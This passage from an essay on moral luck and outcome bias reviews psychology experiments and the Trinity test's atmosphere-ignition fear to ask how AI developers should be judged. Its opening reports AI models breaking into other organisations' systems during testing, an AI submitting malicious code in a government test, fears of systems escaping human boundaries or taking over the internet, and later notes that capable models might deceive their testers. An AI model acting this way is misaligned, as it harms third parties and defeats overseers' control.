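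On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into other organisations' systems during testing. According to the Cyprus Mail, most of the breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged had happened months earlier without the companies' knowledge. A company's response can't have limited the damage from a breach it hadn't detected. Until the disclosures, anyone judging the companies by results would have counted those months as a success. A good outcome is weak evidence of care, and the absence of a known bad outcome is weaker still, especially if the company isn't looking very hard. Admitting a failure counts in a company's favour, but less so if journalists were about to reveal it. The two companies disclosed six more attacks in September, after several media reports had shown that the unauthorised activity was more widespread than people had thought.

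The third case comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In one of its tests, a maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a software project, rejected malicious code. The maintainer's judgment limited the harm, and a busier or more trusting person might have accepted the code. The test is evidence of what the AI system might do, but much weaker evidence of how careful its developer was. A developer that gives outsiders a chance to find such behaviour before release has taken a precaution that a reckless one might skip. A developer that learned the result and released the system unchanged would deserve a different judgment. Someone who assigned blame purely by harm would have no grounds to blame either developer.

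Most of the public criticism in 2026 was about the risk rather than the damage. Cho worried that systems pursuing an assigned goal could escape the boundaries people had set. Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives." Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. The timing also suggests that the amount of harm wasn't the main concern. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July, but the industry's crisis came in September, when Coxon's posts spread widely after he resigned.

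Still, the break-ins probably made people take the risk more seriously. Jonathan Bennett, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that actual harm serves only "to make vivid" how wicked dangerous behaviour was. His view fits what happened in 2026 quite well, but it also suggests that companies whose failures stay hidden will escape criticism they deserve.

When OpenAI launched its Astra model on 3 September, it gave outsiders better evidence than any of these incidents did. The Cyprus Mail reports that the company admitted it was increasingly unable to control or even monitor the systems it was developing and releasing, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it gets harder to understand exactly what models can do as they become more capable. These concerns did not delay the release. The admission counts in OpenAI's favour in one respect, since a more reckless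 company might have kept quiet, but it also means OpenAI can't later claim ignorance. To judge whether the release was reckless, people can ask what precautions the company took given what it knew, without waiting to see what Astra does.

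## Experiments on how people judge by results

People can judge OpenAI by its precautions alone only if they can ignore what Astra later does. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people ignore a result they already know, and they distinguish two mistakes. *Hindsight bias* is overestimating how likely a result looked beforehand, once you know it. *Outcome bias* is rating the quality of a decision by its result when the result adds nothing to what the decider could have known. Someone can make either mistake without the other. For example, a juror might remember correctly that a company put the risk at 5% and still think worse of its decision because people died.

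### How likely it seems afterward

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, reprinted from 1975), Fischhoff gave about 370 students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account and estimated the chances of four possible endings. Four other groups read the same account plus a sentence presenting one of the endings as true. Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Across four events, reporting an ending raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

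This isn't obviously a mistake, since you might learn something about how strong the British were from news of their victory. Fischhoff therefore ran two more experiments in which the ending should have made no difference. In one, 80 students tried to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending, but their estimates were 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't known it. In the other, 94 students guessed what students who didn't know the ending had said. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who hadn't. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. After reading of a British victory, students gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution from their defeats, and they thought they would have noticed its importance even without knowing the ending.

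Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists a success with 890 participants in 2021 and failures in 2024 and 2025. The effect in the successful replication was 0.60 standard deviations (*d* = 0.60), slightly above the 0.5 that psychologists conventionally treat as medium. Hindsight bias may be real but less dependable than its fame suggests.

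### The same operation after a success and a death

People who overestimate how likely a disaster was may criticise the decision for that reason alone. To test whether results also affect judgments more directly, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, told people the odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decides to go ahead. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated this decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), once in a version where the operation succeeded and once in one where the man died. The two versions appeared far apart in a list of 15 cases.

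The average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death. Across seven such pairs of cases, the students rated the decision higher after a good result 44% of the time and higher after a bad result 9% of the time. The rest of the time they gave both cases the same rating, often because they remembered their earlier answer. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the results into account. Seven said no, but as a group those seven had taken them into account. Four of the eight said they had ignored the results, but all four had given higher average ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

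The students might still have suspected that a real doctor knew more than the description mentioned. A later experiment removed that possibility by using small cash gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. Forty people rated the choice to gamble about 10 points higher, on a scale from −30 to 30, when it paid off. They also rated someone who had taken the safer option 5 points higher when they learned that the gamble he turned down would have lost.

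Baron and Hershey suggest that judging by results is a useful habit when people don't know what the decider knew, and that they carry it over into cases where they do know. A result may also draw attention to the arguments that fit it, as when a death on the operating table makes the 8% risk stand out. Baron and Hershey found some evidence for this, but not enough to explain the whole effect.

Twenty students is a very small sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case in a preregistered online study of 692 people, each of whom saw only one result. People rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a very large difference (*d* = 1.10). When the patient had made the decision himself, the difference was smaller but still substantial (*d* = 0.77). The average rating was above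 zero even after a failure, so people still tended to approve of the decision, though less strongly.

Most people in the replication thought they should consider the outcome, unlike the students in 1988. Only 44 said they definitely or probably shouldn't. Some of the others may have taken "the outcome" to mean what might happen, which a doctor should consider. The 44 also rated the decision higher after a success (*d* = 0.64), but with so few people the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

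Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch argue in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that outcome bias and hindsight bias appear to be separate effects. If so, a company that wrote down its 5% risk estimate before a release could protect itself against later claims that the danger was obvious, but people might still think worse of the decision because it ended badly.

### Wrongness, blame and punishment

Rating how well a doctor decided is different from blaming the doctor. Baron and Hershey accept that it can make sense to punish people more for worse consequences, partly because it is usually hard to find out what they knew. Cushman's *Crime and punishment* (2008) compared several kinds of moral judgment and found that people judge how wrong an action was mainly by what the person believed and wanted. When they decide how much to blame or punish someone, they also consider whether that person caused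 harm.

Cushman explains this with two mental processes. In one, people start from the harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they consider what the person intended and expected. Judgments of wrongness come mostly from the second process, while judgments of blame and punishment come from both. If he is right, people would probably say that the two AI companies were equally wrong to release their systems but blame the second company's leaders more. Ordinary people would then partly agree with each side of the debate about moral luck.

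The two processes may not be independent, however. In *Mental states*, a review of this research, Kupfer et al. (2026) point out that people may also infer from a result what someone must have been thinking. Extra blame after a death could therefore be a reaction to the harm or to inferred carelessness.

### Two mothers and a bath

In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery tested these possibilities with a case much like Nagel's. A mother is about to bathe her two-year-old son when the phone rings in the next room. She tells him to stand near the tub, believes he will, and leaves for five minutes. In one version she comes back to find him drowned. In the other he is still standing where she left him.

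In the first study, 196 people each read one version and rated the mother on four seven-point scales. In another, 95 people read both versions and rated both mothers.

| Judgment | Effect of the death when people read one version (*d*) | Effect when they read both (*d*) | Share who rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% |
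| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

People who read only one version blamed the mother more if her son had died. When people could compare the mothers, 87% blamed them equally, so the small average difference came from the other 13%. Another 89 people read both stories and said whether they agreed that one mother was just as blameworthy as the other. Again 87% agreed, and 60% agreed completely. Only 52% agreed that the mothers deserved the same punishment.

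Kneer and Machery recruited a larger group to find out why people judge the unlucky mother more harshly when they read only her story. After exclusions, 566 people each read one version, rated either how wrong the mother's action was or how much punishment she deserved, and then answered questions about the risk. Whether the boy died made no significant difference to what people thought she had known or believed. But those who read that he died were more likely to say that she *should* have believed an accident was likely. They also put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among those who read that he lived, a gap about as big as the one Fischhoff found.

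Kneer and Machery infer that people who learn of the death think it was more likely, so they see the mother as more negligent and judge her more harshly. How negligent people thought she was explained part of the outcome's effect on their judgments of wrongness and punishment, though the outcome may also have influenced those judgments directly. The study didn't measure blame, so it supports the same explanation for blame only indirectly.

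Other experiments support it more directly. *They should have known better* describes two studies of a driver, the second with 341 participants. The result had only a slight effect on blame, and this was mostly because people thought the driver was more negligent when the result was bad. Most participants gave severe punishments only if the driver had been negligent and the result was bad. Nobes and Panagiotaki asked 300 people about someone who kills a suspected intruder, who turns out to be either a burglar or a family friend. The victim's identity made little difference to judgments of blame, wrongness and punishment, but how negligent people thought the killer was made a substantial difference.

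These findings fit Cushman's account of punishment better than his account of blame. In the bath studies, people's judgments of blame resembled their judgments of wrongness, and only their judgments of punishment differed. When people say they blame someone more after a disaster, they may sometimes mean they want a harsher punishment.

### Whether the experiments refute moral luck

Kneer and Machery think their results dissolve the puzzle of moral luck. Philosophers have assumed that people find it natural to blame the unlucky more, but most people who compare the lucky and unlucky cases don't do this. This is a problem for Moore's argument, which starts from how people react to harm. If people's extra resentment mostly disappears when they see both cases, that resentment is weak evidence that people who cause harm are more blameworthy.

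But a survey can't show whether it is correct to judge people by results, because the 87% could be mistaken. At most, the experiments weaken arguments that assume everyone finds it obvious that the unlucky mother is more to blame. They don't weaken Lamond's argument about people who knowingly accept a gamble.

Kneer and Machery asked how blameworthy each mother was *for leaving her son alone*, which both mothers did. They didn't ask about blame for the death, so the question doesn't test Zimmerman's distinction between scope and degree.

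The answers about punishment are harder for opponents of moral luck to explain. Even when people compared the mothers, more than a third gave them different punishments. Enoch and Marmor's point about the state's reasons for unequal punishment doesn't fully explain this, because the question was how much punishment each mother *deserved*, not what a court should do. The harsher punishment for the unlucky mother is also surprising, since she had already lost her son.

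The bath case also differs from the two-company example in that the mother believed her son would stay where he was, so at worst she was negligent, whereas the companies' leaders knew the risk. Kneer and Machery's toymaker is a somewhat closer match. He switches to a foreign supplier whose paint has contained lead before, believes the problem is over, and doesn't test the paint. In one version, three children die of lead poisoning. Among 254 people who each read one version, those who read about the deaths judged him more harshly overall. Like an AI developer, he sells a product after skipping a test, but he too thinks it is safe.

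### When a narrow escape looks like a success

Judging by results can also affect what people do next. In a near miss, someone runs a risk and avoids serious harm partly by chance. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations learn from obvious failures but find it harder to learn from near misses, because managers count them as successes and feel safer afterward. In one of their experiments, all participants saw data about past failures, but only some also learned about near misses.

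Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate. Suppose a company releases a system that it believes has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and nothing goes wrong. The next system may be just as dangerous, but if the company's leaders feel safer, they may take a risk they would have refused before. Ten such releases, each with an independent 5% risk, have about a 40% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, yet the leaders could feel more confident after each one that goes well.

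In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied threats such as a hurricane and a dangerous storm approaching an oil rig, and found that some kinds of near miss make people complacent while others prompt them to act. One crew that survives a storm might conclude that its rig is very strong, while another that survives an equally dangerous storm might conclude that it almost drowned.

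### What people might think of AI builders

Several studies examine whom people blame when AI causes harm, but it is hard to find one that keeps a developer's decision the same and changes only the result. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people's blame for an AI system's developer depended more on the perceived fairness of the system's decision, while their blame for the user depended more on its perceived harmfulness. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), blame for the AI system and the human involved varied with the scenario, but blame for the developer did not. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites earlier work in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

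These findings concern fairness and the details of a scenario, which are different from luck. They don't show how people would judge two developers who took the same gamble with different results, so they don't establish that blame for developers depends little on harm.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, compared how people judged an artificial agent when it caused harm and when, by luck, it didn't. People blamed the agent *less* when it caused harm, and also thought it had known less. Stuart and Kneer tentatively suggest that people want to avoid a gap in which nobody is responsible. If people excuse the machine because they want a human to answer for the harm, they might blame its developer more, but this experiment didn't test that.

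Predictions about the two companies therefore have to be extrapolated from experiments about doctors, mothers and toymakers. After a catastrophe, people would probably think it had been more likely than it looked at the time. In Fischhoff's first experiment, the probability students gave the least likely ending went from 6% to 12% when they read that it had happened, so a risk that honest experts had put at 5% might later look like 10%. People would also probably judge the second company more negligent and want to punish it more severely. The first company's leaders might get credit for good judgment, and their next release might seem safer than it was.

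AI builders' public warnings could reduce how much a catastrophe adds to their blame. In the bath experiment, the death changed what people thought the mother *should* have believed, but not what they thought she did believe. Builders who have said that their work has a 10% chance of killing everyone have already stated their belief, so people would have less to infer about whether they overlooked the danger. But the bypass experiments suggest that people would still think worse of the decision, because everyone in those experiments knew the 8% risk. Builders also disagree about the odds far more than heart surgeons do, so hindsight bias could have a larger effect.

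The experiments are a limited guide to how people would judge AI companies. They mostly involve one death or a few, and many of the participants were Americans answering questions online. The patient in the bypass case stood to benefit from the operation, whereas an AI company would be gambling with the lives of people who might never have agreed. After a million deaths, people might be so angry that comparing the unlucky company with a lucky one would do little to calm them, or they might be so opposed to the gamble that they would condemn the lucky company too.

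Still, the bath studies suggest a way to make judgments of AI builders less dependent on luck. Kneer and Machery note that in ordinary life people rarely compare what happened with what might have happened. An inquiry into a catastrophe could ask its members to judge an equally reckless company whose system did no harm, and an inquiry into a near miss could ask them to imagine the deaths that might have followed. Aiyer and colleagues also cite research in which outcome bias fell when attention was drawn to the decision-maker's intentions. If people judge AI builders as they did the two mothers, such comparisons would lead most to blame the lucky and the unlucky equally, but about half might still want to punish them differently.

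## The 1945 Trinity test and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test called Trinity. Three years earlier, some of them had wondered whether such an explosion might set the air on fire and kill everyone on Earth. It didn't, and physicists now know that it couldn't have, but the scientists had to decide with the knowledge they had then. That makes Trinity a good place to start for anyone who wants to practise judging a gamble separately from its result.

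### Teller's question

In July 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. They were discussing a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would make light nuclei fuse, and Teller asked what that heat would do to the nitrogen in the air. In a 1991 interview printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction incredibly unlikely. Teller was soon convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he got back.

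Compton later wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind." He was right that the race with Germany couldn't excuse this risk. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that if Teller's fear had been correct, a secret German bomb could have caused the same disaster, so building one first would have protected nobody. Teller recalled in a Web of Stories interview that Compton treated the question of atmospheric ignition as a main argument for giving the bomb's designers a separate place to work.

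At Los Alamos, Teller had Konopinski study the problem in more detail. Bethe said that by the time of the test he was completely certain the air wouldn't ignite, and worried only that a component he had helped design would fail. Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe remembered as a joke to relieve the tension. The flash was so bright and lasted so long that James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, first thought the atmosphere had ignited.

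Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller dated the best-known report on the question August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen reactions to spread through the air, but added that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable." That caveat can't show what anyone knew in July 1945. A letter Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 is better evidence. He said the risk had been greater at the first test because their conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. But he was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a reason to exaggerate the earlier uncertainty.

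### Why the air could not burn

Air is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so two of them will fuse and release energy only if they collide at enormous speed. A bomb heats the air around it, which speeds up the nuclei, so some might fuse and heat the next region of air in turn. But hot air also loses energy, because its electrons give off radiation that escapes through the transparent air around it. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy to radiation.

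Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared these two rates. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed, for example, that the nuclei react about as often as their size allows, and that every reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin became uncomfortably small only near 10 million electronvolts, or roughly 116 billion degrees, and they thought no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. In a large fireball, light would carry off additional energy through the Compton effect.

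Bethe (1946) instead estimated how hot the air would get. The inert parts of a bomb weigh many times more than its explosive material, so the surrounding air reaches only about a million degrees, compared with about 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even at 20 million degrees, the energy released by the most likely reactions would be at least 10²⁶ times too small to replace the losses. Each argument provides some protection against errors in the other. If Bethe had badly underestimated the temperature, the other calculation would still have shown the fire dying out.

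Physicists had measured some of the relevant reactions by 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the fear. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory then recalculated the problem with modern methods, deliberately assuming that the reactions were much more likely than the measurements showed. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes an imaginary explosion of 375 megatons, some 25,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Under these assumptions, the nuclear reactions in the air stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion. Batzel, the laboratory's director, concluded that igniting the atmosphere was "completely impossible."

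### Compton's three in a million

In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her report that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. According to Buck, the calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work continued.

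Bethe denied that there had ever been such a probability, writing in reply to Dudley that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, also finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure. The 1946 report gives no probability of catastrophe and no basis for calculating one. When Kent asked about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head."

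Compton may not have said what Buck's article attributes to him. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of his quotes in the article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it because, as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected the article, which portrayed him as gambling with the future of humanity. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since people often leave inaccurate articles uncorrected.

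Probably nobody calculated the three-in-a-million figure, but Compton might have believed it. Bethe told Horgan that Compton hadn't seen the calculations and that the question was still on Compton's mind after the war. Bethe thought the test carried no risk of ending the world, while Compton may have accepted the three-in-a-million risk, which comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths with about 2.3 billion people alive. If he did, he had to justify taking a risk that Bethe didn't believe existed, even though the actual risk was the same for both of them.

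### Were the scientists lucky?

Trinity had a small chance of igniting the atmosphere only in the sense that people weren't sure what would happen. The laws of physics had already fixed the outcome, whereas the result of a die roll is still open when someone is about to roll. If the scientists had repeated the test a million times, the atmosphere would have survived every time.

On Levy's definition of luck, the scientists weren't lucky, because things couldn't easily have gone otherwise. On Enoch and Marmor's broader definition, they were lucky that the bomb couldn't ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, because nobody at Los Alamos controlled how nitrogen behaves. Williams's Gauguin was similarly lucky to have a talent he couldn't be sure of.

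Neither definition settles whether the scientists were reckless. Suppose a man finds a revolver, points it at his neighbour as a joke and pulls the trigger without checking whether it is loaded. Even if all the chambers are empty and the neighbour was never in danger of being shot, the man was reckless, because for all he knew there was a bullet in it. Oppenheimer would have been reckless in the same way if he had told Teller to stop worrying and had tested the bomb without any calculations, but his colleagues did the calculations first. Compton had to rely on other people's calculations, which can be reasonable if those people are competent and honest.

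The same question arises for AI. Whether a particular training method makes a system safe may be a fixed fact that nobody yet knows. A builder who puts the risk at 10% might then be in the position of the physicists in 1942, before they had done the calculations, rather than that of someone rolling a die. Some of the risk could still come from real chance, such as how a system's users happen to behave.

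This changes the example of the two companies, where the 9.5% chance of exactly one catastrophe depends on the risks being independent. If both companies rely on the same safety method, and the 5% is only their doubt about whether it works, there is a 5% chance that both cause a catastrophe and a 95% chance that neither does. With twenty such companies, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 5%, compared with 64% if the risks were independent. The companies' results can differ only if something else differs, such as a hidden flaw in one company's system.

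A failure to investigate is also harder to excuse when the outcome depends on a fixed fact, because study can reveal such a fact but can't predict how a fair die will land. Builders who could have found out whether their method works, but released the system without trying, can't blame a failure entirely on chance. If the system works, their defence is no better than that of the man with the empty revolver.

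### Castle Bravo and the reliability of the calculations

Ord thinks a later test should make people less confident in the scientists' work. On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test called Castle Bravo. The expected yield was 5 megatons according to Ord, or 6 according to a caption in a reprint of Bethe (1950). The actual yield was 15 megatons. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the Los Alamos scientists had assumed that one of them, lithium-7, would contribute nothing. It contributed more energy than the other form, and the explosion spread radiation over a much larger area than they had expected.

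Ord notes that the scientists later made a major error on a similar problem, even though they had spent longer on that calculation than on the ignition problem and knew more about fusion by then. He thinks we should demand less than a 1% chance of a major error before anyone runs a risk like Trinity's, and the later error makes him doubt that the scientists could claim this.

That is a fair warning, but one mistake doesn't tell us how often such calculations go wrong. Bravo was also a different problem, because the scientists needed an accurate estimate of its yield. To rule out ignition they needed only an upper limit, so they could exaggerate every danger. Bethe also had a separate check. The elements in air and water are abundant in stars, and if they reacted easily at up to 20 million degrees, they would already have done so there. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because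 ideas about the temperatures inside stars were themselves partly theoretical.

Even a small chance of error in the calculations can push the risk above a limit as low as Compton's. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the calculations contained a serious mistake and, if they did, a one in a thousand chance that the bomb would ignite the air. The total risk is then 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million, which is more than three times his limit. Nuclear physics alone couldn't have shown that the risk was low enough, because someone also had to judge how likely the physicists were to be wrong.

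### Checked carefully, but in secret

Nautilus presents the episode more favourably. The physicists noticed a possible danger, reported it to the project's leaders and checked it, and Oppenheimer soon stopped worrying. An official history written in 1947 said that "science and common sense" had ruled out igniting the atmosphere.

Ord praises the scientists for taking the danger seriously but thinks they checked it under bad conditions. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, so the calculation got less scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. The scientists also wanted their country to have the bomb, which could have biased them. Ord also thinks a single nation, let alone a handful of scientists, arguably had no right to decide for everyone else whether the checking was good enough. He suggests that the project could have assigned one team to make the best case for stopping and another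 to analyse the problem independently.

Some people made similar complaints at the time. In March 1946, before the Navy's atomic tests at Bikini, the physicist Percy Bridgman warned Bethe that to an outsider, the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. He admitted he was no expert on nuclear physics, and worried mainly that the public would turn against science if it learned how thin the safety argument was.

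A later case suggests that Bridgman had a point. Around 2000, physicists assessed whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, could produce a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Kent reports that they described even an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 on the risk as leaving "a comfortable margin of error," then withdrew the remark after he criticised it. The figure was a limit, not an estimate, and Kent accepts that the true risk was zero if current theory is correct. But the physicists misjudged how much reassurance the rest of the world was entitled to.

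The favourable view seems right about Bethe, who had strong reasons to think the test couldn't ignite the air and had explained them to the people who needed to know. (Whether he and his colleagues should have built the bomb at all, or let the government use it on Japan, is a separate question.) The strength of Ord's complaint that a few people decided for everyone depends on how much doubt remained. You don't need your neighbours' permission to do something you have excellent reason to think can't hurt them. If Compton believed a real risk remained, however small, the complaint applies to him, and much more strongly to AI builders who put the risk of killing everyone at 10% or more.

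### What people in the AI debate take from it

Both sides of the AI debate cite the episode. According to a column in Mint, opponents of federal AI regulation argue that the Manhattan Project's scientists feared igniting the atmosphere, that it didn't ignite, and that fears about AI are equally exotic. This argument applies outcome bias to a whole technology. The atmosphere didn't ignite because of the physics of nitrogen, which has no bearing on AI, and the scientists had good grounds for dismissing the fear only because they investigated it. The columnist replies that only a few scientists shared the fear, that Oppenheimer overrode it after consulting others and reviewing their calculations, and that a world war left little time. She adds that all of AI's inventors and leaders admit that it may bring physical disaster, but this overstates their agreement, since LeCun disagrees.

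Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares Trinity with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks." Häggström finds this eerily similar to the last sentence of the 1946 report. He argues that in both cases people went ahead without knowing it was safe.

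The comparison is flawed because Konopinski and his colleagues wrote their sentence after Trinity. Häggström is also too quick to say that those in charge did not know ignition was impossible. Bethe, who led the theoretical work, was certain that it was, though Compton may not have been. Still, Teller's letter supports the more modest claim that the evidence was weaker before the test than after it.

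The more important difference is that AI companies have weaker grounds for confidence than Bethe had. Bethe argued in 1946 that his conclusions were reliable because the nuclei in heated air have less energy than the nuclei physicists normally studied in the laboratory. He said he would have been much more cautious about higher energies, where new phenomena would certainly appear. AI companies have to extrapolate in the riskier direction, from systems they have tested to more capable ones, and they have no theory as well confirmed as the one Bethe used. Häggström notes that a capable model might also deceive the people testing it, a problem Bethe did not have with nitrogen.

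Bethe expected that no conceivable future bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but he didn't treat one successful explosion as proof. He wrote that a new and detailed study of a bomb's particular features would be "absolutely essential" before anyone tested it. By that standard, OpenAI couldn't rely on the harmless release of GPT-4 as proof that a more powerful model would be safe to release.

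## How the makers of the atomic bomb have been judged since 1945

Bethe was right that the bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, and it worked as the weapon the Army had ordered. Three weeks after Trinity, an American bomber destroyed Hiroshima, and three days later another destroyed much of Nagasaki. Estimates of the dead range from roughly 100,000 to over 200,000, according to Pew Research Center (2025).

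People have argued since 1945 about how much blame the scientists who built the atomic bomb deserve. The verdicts have changed, even though what the scientists knew and chose in 1945 has not. A verdict depends at least partly on luck if different later events would have changed it while the person's evidence and decisions stayed the same.

### Racing a rival who had dropped out

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in February 1939 that splitting uranium atoms might produce an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls trying to put the idea out of his mind, because he thought scientists had no business making weapons of mass destruction. But he feared that German scientists would have fewer scruples. After Germany invaded Poland that September, he decided to work on a bomb so that nobody would use one. He reasoned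 that if Hitler had the bomb, only the threat of retaliation could stop him from dropping it.

Many of his colleagues had the same motive. In June 1945, a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, wrote to the government about the bomb's political consequences. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) gives fear of a German bomb as the main reason American scientists had pressed for such a large effort.

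Their fear turned out to be mistaken. In June 1942, German physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the resources they had. According to the introduction to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* (1945), that ended the bomb project, although the physicists kept trying to build a reactor. Los Alamos didn't open until 1943, so in the fact-relative sense, the Allied scientists were building a deterrent against a bomb that Germany was no longer trying to make.

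They couldn't have known this at the start. German scientists had discovered fission, and the Allies had good reason to think Hitler would use any weapon he got. Glenn Seaborg, a chemist on Franck's committee, told the Academy of Achievement that young people who call the bomb a mistake didn't live through the time when "we thought we were losing the race with Adolf Hitler." Fischhoff's experiments partly support him, because people who know Germany failed will find it hard to imagine how likely a German bomb once seemed.

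Some criticism of the early decision doesn't depend on hindsight, however. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) writes that he came to regard his argument for a deterrent as folly. He says hindsight showed him this, but he could have asked in 1939 whether threats would deter a man like Hitler. If he didn't think hard enough about that question then, his reasoning was at fault whether or not Germany ever built a bomb.

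### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944 and soon doubted that he should be there. Even with enormous resources, the Americans were still far from a bomb, so Germany seemed unlikely to have one in time. In March, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remark over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. An American intelligence team then found evidence in Strasbourg that Germany had no large bomb project, and The New York Review of Books reports that this news convinced him to leave.

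Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he says that before he left, security officers showed his superior a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He easily refuted it, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore couldn't learn from his example when it might have influenced them.

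In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed in building a bomb. This praise can't be for results, because his departure did nothing to stop the bomb. But if the intelligence team had been fooled and Germany had destroyed London in 1945, many people would have called him a deserter, even though he had acted on the same evidence. His 1995 Nobel Peace Prize doesn't settle how good the decision was either, since the committee honoured him for the work to reduce the role of nuclear weapons that took up much of the rest of his life.

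Rotblat also described why others stayed. Most often they were curious whether their calculations were correct, and they thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some believed a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives. Others agreed the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought these people were a minority, and that most of his colleagues had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide.

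The scientists should be judged differently depending on why they worked on the bomb. Wanting to save lives might justify building a terrible weapon, but curiosity and ambition can't. Anyone who judges the scientists only by Hiroshima will miss this difference, because all of these motives led to the same bomb.

The scientists also didn't all know the same things. Franck and colleagues wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of what Germany might achieve until the last day of the war in Europe. If so, nobody can fairly blame them for not leaving when Rotblat did, because they lacked the information that changed his mind. They no longer had that excuse after Germany surrendered in May 1945, about ten weeks before the Trinity test, and anyone who had joined because of Germany then needed another reason to continue.

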